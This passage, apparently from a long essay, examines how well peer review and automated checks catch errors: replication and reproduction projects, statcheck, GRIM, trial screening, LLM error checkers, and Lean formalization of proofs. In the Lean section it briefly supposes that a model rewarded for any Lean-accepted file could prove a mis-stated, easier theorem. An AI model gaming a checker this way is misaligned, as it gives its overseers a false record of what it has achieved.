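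The failures probably reflect a mixture of false positives and exaggerated effects. The p-values of the failed replications were spread almost as evenly as they would be if there were no effects to find. If all the effects had been real but half as large as reported, the failed replications should often have come close to significance. In the Nature and Science project, which had enough participants to detect halved effects, 8 of the 21 findings still failed to replicate. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, estimated that the true effects were on average 71% as large as reported, and concluded that false positives and exaggeration both contributed.

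Published effects can be exaggerated even when no single paper contains a mistake. Suppose a treatment improves a test score by one point, and the studies of it are so small that their estimates have a standard error of one point. Only studies that estimate a gain of about two points or more will reach significance. If journals publish only those, every published estimate will be about double the true effect or more. A referee who sees one of the manuscripts can't know about the unpublished studies.

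Selection of this kind seems to be common. Tyner and colleagues went through all the results in 200 of the SCORE papers and found that 89.6% of the 3,066 claims were statistically significant. Part of the gap between expected and observed replication rates therefore comes from what journals and authors choose to publish, rather than from flaws a more careful referee would have caught. A referee could still notice when a study is small and its effect implausibly large.

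### Failures without errors, and errors without failures

A replication can fail by chance even when the original paper was right. At 92% power, about 8 of 97 real effects would fail to replicate, so chance alone explains few of the 62 failures in psychology.

Replicators also make mistakes. In the Brazilian project, a committee that had not seen the results excluded 53 of 143 completed replications, most often because the laboratory had departed from the plan, analysed the wrong unit or used too few samples. Before releasing their first results, the coordinators compared the compiled data with the laboratories' own calculations. They later found that this check had missed several errors, and had to revise the data for 26 of the 143 replications (18%).

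Excluding the invalid replications made little difference to the overall rate, which is some evidence that sloppy replication did not cause most of the failures. The Brazilian team also compared laboratories that repeated the same experiment. The laboratories' results typically differed less from one another than from the original, so something about the published experiments was unusual. But the laboratories still disagreed a good deal, even though they worked from the same original method and had no stake in the answer.

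A third possibility is that the original study and the replication tested different things. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that showed Americans material about President Obama. Someone repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on why the effect occurred. In SCORE, replications of 9.7% of papers found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If none of the effects existed, chance would produce about 2.5%, so some of the reversals probably reflect a real difference in circumstances or a flaw in one of the studies.

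A successful replication doesn't guarantee that the original study was sound either. Suppose a school offers optional extra lessons and finds that the pupils who attend get better marks. Keen pupils are more likely to attend, so any school that repeats the study will probably find the same difference, even if the lessons teach nothing. Most of these projects stayed close to the original methods so that nobody could blame a failure on the changes. They therefore repeated any flaws in those methods, such as a faulty questionnaire or the lack of a control group, and a paper with a serious design error could count as a success.

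The Brazilian project let laboratories correct obvious faults in a method, such as the wrong sequence for a primer (a short piece of DNA that picks out the gene to be measured). Having to order the primer gives a laboratory a reason to check the sequence, so it may catch an error that a referee can overlook.

Replication rates depend on several things that reviewers could not have seen as well as some that they could, and they don't capture design errors that the replication repeats. They are therefore better evidence that review is a weak guarantee of sound findings than a measure of how many errors reviewers miss.

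### Rerunning the original analysis

Reproduction rates are a closer measure of errors than replication rates, because the same analysis of the same data should give the same number. SCORE researchers looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them for only 24%. They tried to reproduce results from 143 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74% were reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely.

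| What the team had | Approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Data rebuilt from public sources, such as a census | 38% | 11% |
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |

The lower figure for rebuilt data does not show that those papers had more errors, because a team that downloads census records and has to guess which households the authors excluded could easily guess wrong. The fairest test uses the original data and code, and even then almost a quarter of the papers did not exactly reproduce the published result.

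Older projects show the same dependence on what authors share. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018) asked for the data and code behind 204 papers in Science and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%. For most of the rest, the authors did not supply what was needed to try. In machine learning, Raff (2019) tried to write working versions of the methods in 255 papers from the text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. A failed attempt might mean that the method doesn't work, or only that the paper left out a setting.

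A result can also reproduce perfectly and still be wrong. The Institute for Replication organises teams that rerun papers in economics and political science. In its first mass reproduction, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) got the published numbers again for more than 85% of 110 papers, yet found coding errors in about a quarter. The institute has since held a contest between human, AI-assisted and AI-led teams.

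SCORE also tested how much results depend on the analyst's choices. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts received the data and the question and decided how to answer it. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of cases, found no clear effect in 24% and found the opposite effect in 2%. Only 34% of their estimates fell within a narrow margin of the original. A referee who sees one reasonable analysis, correctly carried out, has nothing to object to and may not suspect that another reasonable analysis would have found no clear effect.

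Papers that did well on one of SCORE's tests were only slightly more likely to do well on another, so an editor who confirms that a paper's code runs learns little about whether its finding would replicate with new data.

### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Several projects asked other researchers to predict the outcomes before the replications. Some used surveys, and some used prediction markets, in which people trade shares that pay out only if a finding replicates. If a share that pays one dollar sells for 70 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of replication at 70%.

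The markets for the Nature and Science experiments predicted 18 of 21 outcomes correctly. Someone who predicted that everything would replicate would have been right about 13. The markets' accuracy also makes it harder to blame the failures on the replicators, since traders could hardly have foreseen which teams would make mistakes. Twardy (2021), who led the SCORE market project, reported that in a pooled analysis of this and three earlier studies, covering 103 replications, markets were right 73% of the time and surveys slightly less often.

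SCORE repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with forecasts for 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, by Mody and colleagues, checked them against 37 replications. Prediction markets and related surveys had a median accuracy of 73%, and structured group discussions 68%. (The Center for Open Science quotes 76% and 78%, but those are the best of several scores.) Each method ranked a finding that replicated above one that did not about 76% of the time. With so few replications, the accuracy figures could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

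In Brazil, the 70 experimental researchers who made forecasts were too optimistic overall but had some idea of which experiments would hold up. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the strength of the replication evidence. The team suspects that laboratory biology is harder to judge by intuition than psychology.

These forecasters evidently had doubts about papers that had already passed review. Referees may have the same doubts, but journals ask them whether a paper is sound and interesting, and they can't easily cite a mere feeling that the effect won't replicate as a flaw.

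Sceptics reply that forecasters may not have any special knowledge, because much of the information that helps predict replication is printed in the paper. Twardy notes that a simple model using only the original p-values does nearly as well as the markets. In the economics project, the p-values and sample sizes of the original studies tracked replication more closely than the traders' beliefs did. Only one of the eight studies with an original p-value below 0.01 failed to replicate, compared with six of the other ten.

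This objection weakens the case for markets, but it makes review look worse. If a p-value just under 0.05 is a warning sign anyone can read, editors could ask for more data then without consulting a crowd. Twardy also pointed out that the simple models and the markets made different predictions, and thought 80% to 90% accuracy should be possible, but the later SCORE forecasts did not reach that.

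Even a good forecaster would raise far too many false alarms to justify rejecting individual papers. Among 100 findings, half of which would fail to replicate, a forecaster who is right 73% of the time about both kinds would flag 36 or 37 of the 50 that would fail, but also 13 or 14 of the 50 that would replicate. The forecaster also could not tell any author what to fix. The forecasts would still help a funder decide which findings to replicate first.

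Automated forecasts would be cheaper, but SCORE's were poor. Rajtmajer and colleagues, in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three AI systems using methods such as simulated markets and knowledge graphs, and none reliably distinguished replicable claims from the rest. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a later public contest. In the first round, ten teams made forecasts for 132 claims, and none beat the score from giving every claim a 50% chance. In the second, each of the 15 teams had at least one model that beat that baseline, although picking a team's best model after the results are known overstates how well the team could forecast.

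## Automated consistency checks on published papers

Software can check whether the numbers printed in a paper agree with one another, though it is poor at predicting which findings will replicate. Most of these checks don't require the authors' data or knowledge of the subject. They have found errors in thousands of papers that referees and editors had already approved.

### Recomputing p-values

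Psychologists usually report a statistical test with a test statistic, degrees of freedom and a p-value. The test statistic expresses the size of an effect relative to the uncertainty in the data, and the degrees of freedom depend mainly on how many people took part. The p-value follows from these two numbers, so anyone can recompute it.

Suppose a paper reports "t(28) = 1.90, p < .05", where 1.90 is the test statistic and 28 the degrees of freedom. The correct p-value is about .07, which is above the usual threshold for significance, so the paper has claimed an effect because of a wrong number.

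Statcheck, a free program by Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp, converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the American Psychological Association's format, and recomputes each p-value. It labels a mismatch with the reported p-value an inconsistency, or a gross inconsistency if the two values fall on opposite sides of .05.

Statcheck allows for rounding. A result of t(28) = 2.0 gives p = .055, but the researchers might have rounded a value just under 2.05 down to 2.0. Since 2.05 gives p = .0498, statcheck accepts "p < .05". It can also allow for one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. If "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the article, statcheck accepts any result that would be right for a one-tailed test. A wrong two-tailed result can therefore pass because the article used "directional" about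 something else.

In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It could read results in 16,695 of them. Of these, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. Among individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% grossly so. The rates per article were higher because a typical article reported 11 p-values. The error rate stayed level or fell slightly over the 29 years.

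The gross errors created significant results more often than they hid them. Of the p-values reported as significant, 1.56% should have been non-significant, while 0.97% of those reported as non-significant should have been significant. Because authors reported far more significant results, roughly 3,100 errors created a significant result and 500 hid one. Nuijten and colleagues calculate that these errors inflated the share of significant findings by 2.2 percentage points, averaged over journals and years. Weighting every p-value equally instead gives about one percentage point.

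Some authors may deliberately round a p-value of .054 down to .05, as about 20% of psychologists in an earlier survey admitted doing. Others may recheck only the results they dislike, much as referees seem to have read the invented antibiotics trial less critically when it had a positive result. Or the errors may be random, and journals may prefer papers in which an error produced a significant result.

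Like replication rates, these counts don't measure how often referees catch errors, but the errors they cover were all visible on the page. In *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, an APS podcast interview, Nuijten said that reviewers could spot these errors but don't, because they are busy and often have little training in statistics.

A mismatch also doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong. Nuijten's example was a t-value of 10.5 printed as 1.5, which makes a sound result look nonsignificant. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found at least one inconsistency in 67 of 173 articles, after leaving out an article in which all 15 tests of one kind were inconsistent. One of those 15 was printed as χ²(120) = 9.8, p = .002, but a χ² of 9.8 with 120 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of almost exactly 1. With one degree of freedom, the p-value would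 be .002, as printed. The 120 may simply be the number of participants, printed where the degrees of freedom belonged, in which case the article's conclusion stands.

### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

In 2016 the statcheck project began posting automatic reports to PubPeer about published papers. Two of the papers were by the psychologist Thomas Schmidt and colleagues. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt (2016) checked the 35 results the program had flagged in the two papers and found that only five were mistakes.

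Most of the others were p-values that Schmidt's team had deliberately adjusted. Researchers should adjust p-values upwards when they run many tests, or when their data violate certain assumptions of a test. The adjusted p-value no longer matches the test statistic, so statcheck flags it. If the researchers forget the adjustment, the numbers match and the paper passes. Schmidt saw people on Twitter boasting that their papers had passed, and thought some of them should perhaps have been worried.

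Nuijten and colleagues had mentioned this problem but thought it negligible, because only 0.3% of their articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of the best-known correction, and 0.03% mentioned another, Huynh-Feldt. Schmidt found "Bonferroni" in 7.6% of about 800 papers on his own computer. He also pointed out that two of the 49 articles in the developers' hand-checked sample used the Huynh-Feldt correction. If the 0.03% figure were right, the chance of that would be one in 10,000, so the word search probably missed many cases.

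In *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies*, the developers then tested the program on 1,120 results. A later review, *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, reports that statcheck's detection rate in validation studies was above 83%. Schmidt calculated a detection rate of 52% from the developers' data.

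The two figures seem to differ mainly in whether they count errors in the 435 results that statcheck could not read. The program flagged 48 of the results it could read, and 29 of those flags were right. Schmidt estimated that it missed another 27 errors. About 5% of all the results were wrong, so if errors were equally common among the unread results, about 22 of the 27 missed errors were among them. Excluding those, statcheck caught 29 of about 34 errors, or 85%. The lower figure is the relevant one for readers who want to know what share of a paper's wrong p-values the program will find.

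On either count, 40% of the flags were false alarms. The statcheck website gives an accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9% for the results the program reads, but about 95% of p-values are right, so a program that never flagged anything would be about 95% accurate.

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, shows why statcheck misses so many results. It can skip a result that has a semicolon instead of a comma, uses square brackets, or gives an effect size before the p-value. It also misclassified some other statistics as chi-squared tests and flagged them as errors. Böschen, who wrote a competing program for extracting results, concludes that nobody should use statcheck as a spell checker for statistics. That seems too strong for journals that enforce the APA format. Böschen tested statcheck on 187 invented results, which shows what it can miss but not how often it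 does so in real papers.

### Journals that adopted the program

*Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared two psychology journals that had started using statcheck during peer review with two similar journals that had not. It covered more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Both ordinary inconsistencies and those that changed whether a result was statistically significant fell considerably faster at the journals using statcheck.

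Journals chose whether to adopt statcheck, and those that did may have tightened their other checks too. The study also counted errors only in results that software could extract, so an author could have removed a flag without correcting the number by moving it to a table, where statcheck usually can't read it. Correcting the number is probably easier, though. The evidence that statcheck removes errors is better than the evidence for most of the reminders and checklists that journals have tried, perhaps because statcheck shows authors exactly which result to look at.

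Flags seem to work best when authors see them before publication. Authors can then fix real errors quickly and explain false alarms to an editor. When the flags appeared on PubPeer instead, the German Psychological Society demanded that the incorrect ones be deleted, and Schmidt complained that readers could not tell whether a post was a reminder to type carefully or an accusation of misconduct.

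### Impossible averages

Another check needs only an average and the number of people who answered. If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their answers add up to a whole number, so the average must be a whole number divided by 28. An average of 5.19 is impossible, because 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 to 5.21.

Brown and Heathers's GRIM test ("granularity-related inconsistency of means") checks whether reported averages are mathematically possible. In *The GRIM Test*, they looked at 260 recent psychology articles from leading journals and could apply the test to 71. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several.

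The test works only for small groups. When 28 people answer one question, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point can occur, so the test would catch about 72% of wrong averages if their digits were random. With 80 people it would catch 20%, and with 100 or more it would catch none. Averaging over several questions has the same effect as adding people. If 28 people answer four questions each, the average is a whole number divided by 112, so any two digits are possible.

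An impossible average can also have an innocent explanation. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the average could be 5.19, because 140/27 rounds to 5.19. In that case, the paper has an incomplete description rather than a wrong result. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, attributes most impossible averages to carelessness and only a few to dishonesty.

Many impossible numbers in one group's work are harder to explain away than a single one. *Statistical heartburn* examined four papers on pizza from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab and found gross inconsistencies and impossible values without access to the data. All four had gone through the usual checks before publication.

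### Implausible groups in clinical trials

Before treatment in a randomised trial, the groups should differ in traits such as age and weight by about as much as chance would produce. Much larger differences suggest the randomisation failed or a number is wrong. Groups that are nearly identical on every measure are also suspicious, because people who invent data may make the groups too similar.

The British anaesthetist John Carlisle used this idea to screen 5,087 trials published from 2000 to 2015. Akst reports in *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed* that about 80 of the papers raised concern, and more than half of those very likely contained errors in key data. Carlisle accepted that some were mistakes but thought others probably involved deliberate falsification.

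Critics objected to the assumptions behind the calculation. It treats the measures in a trial as independent, but taller people tend to be heavier, so if one group happens to be taller, it will probably be heavier too, and the method counts one coincidence twice. In some trials, researchers also balance the groups on purpose, for example by age, which makes them more alike than chance would.

A mislabelled column can have a much larger effect. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, their ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, and the groups' average ages differ by one year. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. But if the table lists the standard error, which is 1 year, as the standard deviation, the chance appears to be less than one in 100 billion, even though the patient data and the randomisation may be sound.

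The screening therefore can't show how many of the 80 trials had unreliable results, but it gives an editor good reason to ask for the data. Even a sound method would need a very strict threshold, because a one-in-100 coincidence would turn up about 50 times in 5,087 trials.

### Checking whole papers with a language model

Each of these programs looks for one kind of error in one kind of number. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for any objective mistake in a paper, including wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs, miscalculated tables and contradictions between a table and the text. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes. Another checked the list, removed apparent false alarms and marked the mistakes that might be substantive.

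An automated checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading AI conferences, and the journal TMLR. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. More than half of the flags concerned mathematics.

| Venue | Papers | Flags per paper, earliest period | Flags per paper, 2025 | Papers with a possibly substantive mistake, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
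| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

The researchers themselves examined all 316 possible mistakes that the checker had flagged in a sample of 60 papers, and confirmed 263, or 83%. They sampled only papers in which the checker had marked at least one mistake as possibly substantive, so the 83% may not hold for other papers. Some of the false alarms came from faulty conversion of the PDF, such as a lost square root sign, and others from unusual notation that the paper had properly defined.

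The checker also missed errors, catching 60% of the 90 that the researchers planted in copies of five of their own papers. If both rates applied to all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about six and a half objective mistakes, of which the checker found about four. This estimate is rough because the 60% comes from planted errors.

Most of the mistakes were minor. The researchers rated 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, the checker rated 76 as substantive, and they agreed on 62. A mistake counted as substantive if it might change some of the results or how readers interpret them, or if it was likely to confuse a typical reader. Because this definition is broad, the figures in the last column of the table are not the share of papers with a wrong main conclusion.

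Some of the mistakes were serious. In an ICLR 2020 paper on control problems, a proof compared a rule that always picks the same action with a rule that picks actions at random from a continuous range. The proof used a ratio of probabilities that does not exist in that case, and the mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. A theorem in an ICLR 2021 paper was false as stated, which the researchers confirmed with a counterexample consisting of two graphs of two points each.

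The rise over time is harder to interpret. Later papers may have longer appendices, which leave more room for mistakes, but the number of flags also rose when the researchers ran the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. They suspect that authors and referees are increasingly rushed, as submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026. But they give only one precision figure for all years, so part of the increase could be false alarms about newer papers.

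The checker also proposed correct fixes for 157 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, or 65%. The abstract gives the figure as 75.8% of the mistakes identified, but that is 157 of 207, which leaves out the 33 mistakes for which the checker proposed no fix. A reader has to compare the abstract with the results to notice the difference.

A check cost less than 50 cents per paper, so the main expense is the time people spend deciding which flags are correct.

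### Wrong designs with consistent numbers

Suppose researchers test a sleeping pill on 60 patients. The 30 who get the pill sleep in a quiet ward, and the 30 who get a placebo sleep in a noisy one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the pill group rates its sleep at 5.30 on average and the placebo group at 4.20, with t(58) = 3.20, p = .002.

Statcheck would pass this result because the p-value is right. The GRIM test would pass it too, because both averages are possible for 30 people. If chance decided who got the pill, the groups' ages and weights would be consistent with random assignment, and Carlisle's method would find nothing wrong. Yet the study can't show whether the pill or the quiet ward helped the patients sleep.

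The GPT-5 checker might not have reported the problem either, because Bianchi and colleagues told it not to comment on the design of experiments, so that it would report only mistakes with a clear right answer. AI systems that write whole reviews can comment on design, but those comments are harder to verify.

Invented data can also pass these checks, because someone who makes up answers for 60 patients and analyses them correctly will get possible averages and matching p-values. If the researchers with the sleeping pill never mention the wards in their paper, neither software nor a careful referee can find the flaw from the text.

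## Refereed proofs and machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof is supposed to give readers everything they need to confirm the theorem, whereas a report on a sleeping pill can omit a fact that would invalidate its conclusion. Each line of a proof either follows from what came before or doesn't. Mathematics therefore shows how well people check work when all the evidence is on the page and the standard of correctness is unusually clear.

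### How mathematicians judge short proofs

Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians judge short arguments. When they doubted a step, they sometimes proved it in full and sometimes tried a few examples and moved on. Examples can mislead, since *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every integer *n* from 0 to 39, but not for 40. The mathematicians also read an argument differently if they thought a student had written it.

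In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which suggests they were working out why one line followed from another. The mathematicians still disagreed about whether some of the proofs were valid, though all the proofs were short.

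Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether one elementary calculus proof was valid (*On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*). About 27% said it was valid and 73% said it was invalid, so two picked at random would have disagreed about 40% of the time.

The theorem is that the integral of 1/*x* is the natural logarithm of *x*. The usual rule for integrating powers of *x* would require dividing by zero here, so the proof applies the rule to nearby powers and takes the limit. This relies on an unjustified assumption that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is true in this case but not in general. For example, a spike that gets taller and narrower can keep an area of 1 even though its height at any fixed point eventually drops to zero.

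Most of the mathematicians who had accepted the proof still accepted it after reading this objection. Presumably they thought the author could leave such a routine step to the reader. So at least some of the disagreement was about how much a proof has to spell out, rather than about who had read it carefully. These studies can't give a detection rate for referees, because referees read much longer proofs in their own specialities.

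### The referees of the Kepler proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Hales and a student, Samuel Ferguson, had reduced the problem to about 5,000 arrangements and used computers to show that none of them is denser than the pyramid. The proof consisted of roughly 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

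The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, recruited 12 referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. They held a seminar on the proof and worked on it for about four years. They chose individual statements to check, sometimes spending weeks on one, and found every one correct. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". The journal published a shortened version in 2005.

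Spot checks are weaker evidence for a proof than for most other work, because one wrong statement can leave the theorem unproved. If one statement in 200 were wrong, 100 random checks would miss every error about 61% of the time. The referees probably did better by choosing statements that looked doubtful.

Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, which he estimated would take about 20 years of labour. He and 21 co-authors finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. They worked from a reorganised version of the argument, and in 2010 Hales and colleagues had published a list of errors in the original. The theorem was true and the errors could be fixed, but 12 referees had not been able to establish either.

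### Voevodsky's errors

Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. In his essay *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), he described how two errors led him to proof assistants.

In 1999 and 2000 Voevodsky gave lectures based on a paper he had written about seven years earlier. Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that nobody could rescue the lemma as stated. A weaker lemma was enough for everything that depended on the original.

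Several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their own work without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky wrote that readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks like other arguments they know to be right. Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine mathematicians for *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs* and found that some relied on other people having read a published proof. If every reader does this, a proof can become widely read and well regarded without anyone checking it.

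The other error, in a theorem Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published in 1991, lasted longer. Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample in 1998, but he could not say which step of their proof was wrong, so the mistake might have been in the counterexample instead. Other mathematicians stopped using the theorem, but no one settled the question in public, and Voevodsky continued to believe the proof until 2013.

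By then he was using the proof assistant Coq for his own work. He had wanted to develop more complicated mathematics but didn't know who would check it, since mistakes in much simpler arguments had taken years to find.

### What Lean checks

Most mathematicians who formalize their work now use Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to the problem Voevodsky described, since no researcher can personally verify every result.

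Someone first writes the theorem in Lean's language. Many of the definitions it uses come from Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that experts have checked. A person or an AI system then writes the proof, often as a series of commands such as "use induction on *n*". Lean expands the commands into a record of every logical step. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

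In *Lean*, notes from a lecture at MIT, Subramanian (2026) explains that Lean suits AI because only the kernel has to be reliable, not whatever produced the proof. The kernel checks the same steps whoever wrote them, whereas a referee who admires an author may skip one. Until someone filled the gap, the kernel would also have rejected the calculus proof that divided the 109 mathematicians.

A Lean file doesn't always contain a full proof. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. They can also add an axiom that assumes what they were meant to prove. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) lists simple checks for both, which a computer can run in moments.

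The kernel could contain a bug. Lean had such a bug, which its developers described in August 2026, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on the formalization expert Kevin Buzzard's site. But de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that Lean can export a proof for other programs to check. A false theorem would then have to pass two or more kernels written by different people, so a proof that passes them all is about as certain as mathematics gets.

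Someone also has to run the check, and until then a formal proof is no better evidence than an ordinary manuscript. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, the result was 13 million lines long and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on it until Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine, on which the code compiled. *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a result OpenAI posted on 4 December came with a formal proof that nobody had yet run.

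### What people still have to check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. People have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they care about.

Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A short Lean version of the theorem is false because it covers all of Lean's "natural numbers", which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

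That slip does little harm, because no one can prove a false statement and the attempt will expose the error. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number *N* there is a *p* such that *p* is greater than *N* **and** both *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. Suppose someone instead writes that there is a *p* such that **if** *p* is greater than *N*, then both are prime. Choosing *p* = 0 makes this true, because 0 is never greater than *N*, so the condition never applies. Lean would accept a proof of one or two lines, but that proof would establish nothing about twin primes.

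Researchers may train AI models by rewarding any file that Lean accepts, which would reward a proof of an easier theorem as much as a proof of the intended one. So checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem matters most when a model has written both the statement and the proof.

The work involved in a formal statement depends on the definitions it needs, not on the length of the proof. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), a result about the Riemann zeta function that OpenAI released in October 2026 has a 199-page proof, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. By contrast, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

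The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages, falls between these cases. The startup Axiom Math formalized it in November 2026, and a reader would have to check the definitions in about 5,600 lines of its code. Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom had proved it. The theorem gives a complete list of certain objects, so if an entry were missing, the statement would be false and could not be proved. This reasoning doesn't rule out the opposite mistake, a definition so broad that it covers objects that don't belong on the list.

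A correct formal statement may still differ from the one people have in mind. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, explain that the proof covers fluids driven by an outside force, while most people who mention the problem mean fluids without one. The formalization took 17 hours, but mathematicians still had to compare the Lean statement with the claim.

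Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem takes much less skill than refereeing the proof. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that AI systems had formalized his own papers correctly. He already knew what the theorems were meant to say, so an outsider would probably need longer. The research group Epoch AI, which had AI formalize 18 open problems for a benchmark, warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that some of the formal statements might be wrong.

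### Errors in the mathematical literature

Flyspeck took more than a decade. Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and two months later the company could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. By 10 November, mathematicians also had a formal proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott had announced a proof in 2013, but it had early problems and grew to more than 500 pages.

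When proofs are easy to formalize, it becomes possible to find errors in papers that referees passed long ago. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The true number may be higher, because someone who formalizes a theorem can prove it differently from the paper and never use a faulty step.

Meta's AI formalizations of 26 textbooks, released in May 2026, turned out to be full of errors. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

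Researchers can also look for false theorems without formalizing anything. In *Searching for errors in mathematical papers with GPT-6.1 Sol* (October 2026), a team from MathArena, which tests AI models on mathematics, had an OpenAI model extract the main theorems from preprints and search for counterexamples. The team then had each counterexample verified and rated for severity. Tim Gehrunger, a team member, summarised the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

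| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording fails in an edge case, but the meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

A theorem that mistakenly allows zero, like Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, would probably count as an edge case. The method can't detect an invalid proof of a true theorem, and the model may have missed some counterexamples, so the share of papers with major errors could be well above 6%.

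The drop to 1.5% rests on only two papers. At the earlier rate, there would have been about eight. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the true rate for the later papers could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. The fall in the share of papers with any counterexample, from 64% to 39%, is much more certain.

Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason is that authors now run their drafts through an AI model and fix the errors it finds, as many colleagues told him they do. He also suggests that AI systems wrote parts of the newer papers, and that a model may be worse at finding errors in AI-written arguments. The literature is getting better if authors are fixing their drafts, but it may not be if errors have only become harder for a model to find.

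More than a quarter of preprints in the later period acknowledged using AI. Even if the model had missed every major error in that quarter, the rate would have fallen only from 6% to about 4.5%. Hidden errors could explain the whole drop only if about three quarters of the papers contained AI-written arguments, most of them undisclosed, and the model missed every major error in them. That seems unlikely, so better drafts probably account for much of the improvement. A third possibility is that the model had seen some of the older papers, and later corrections to them, during training. The team could test these explanations by formalizing a random sample of the newer papers.

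### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

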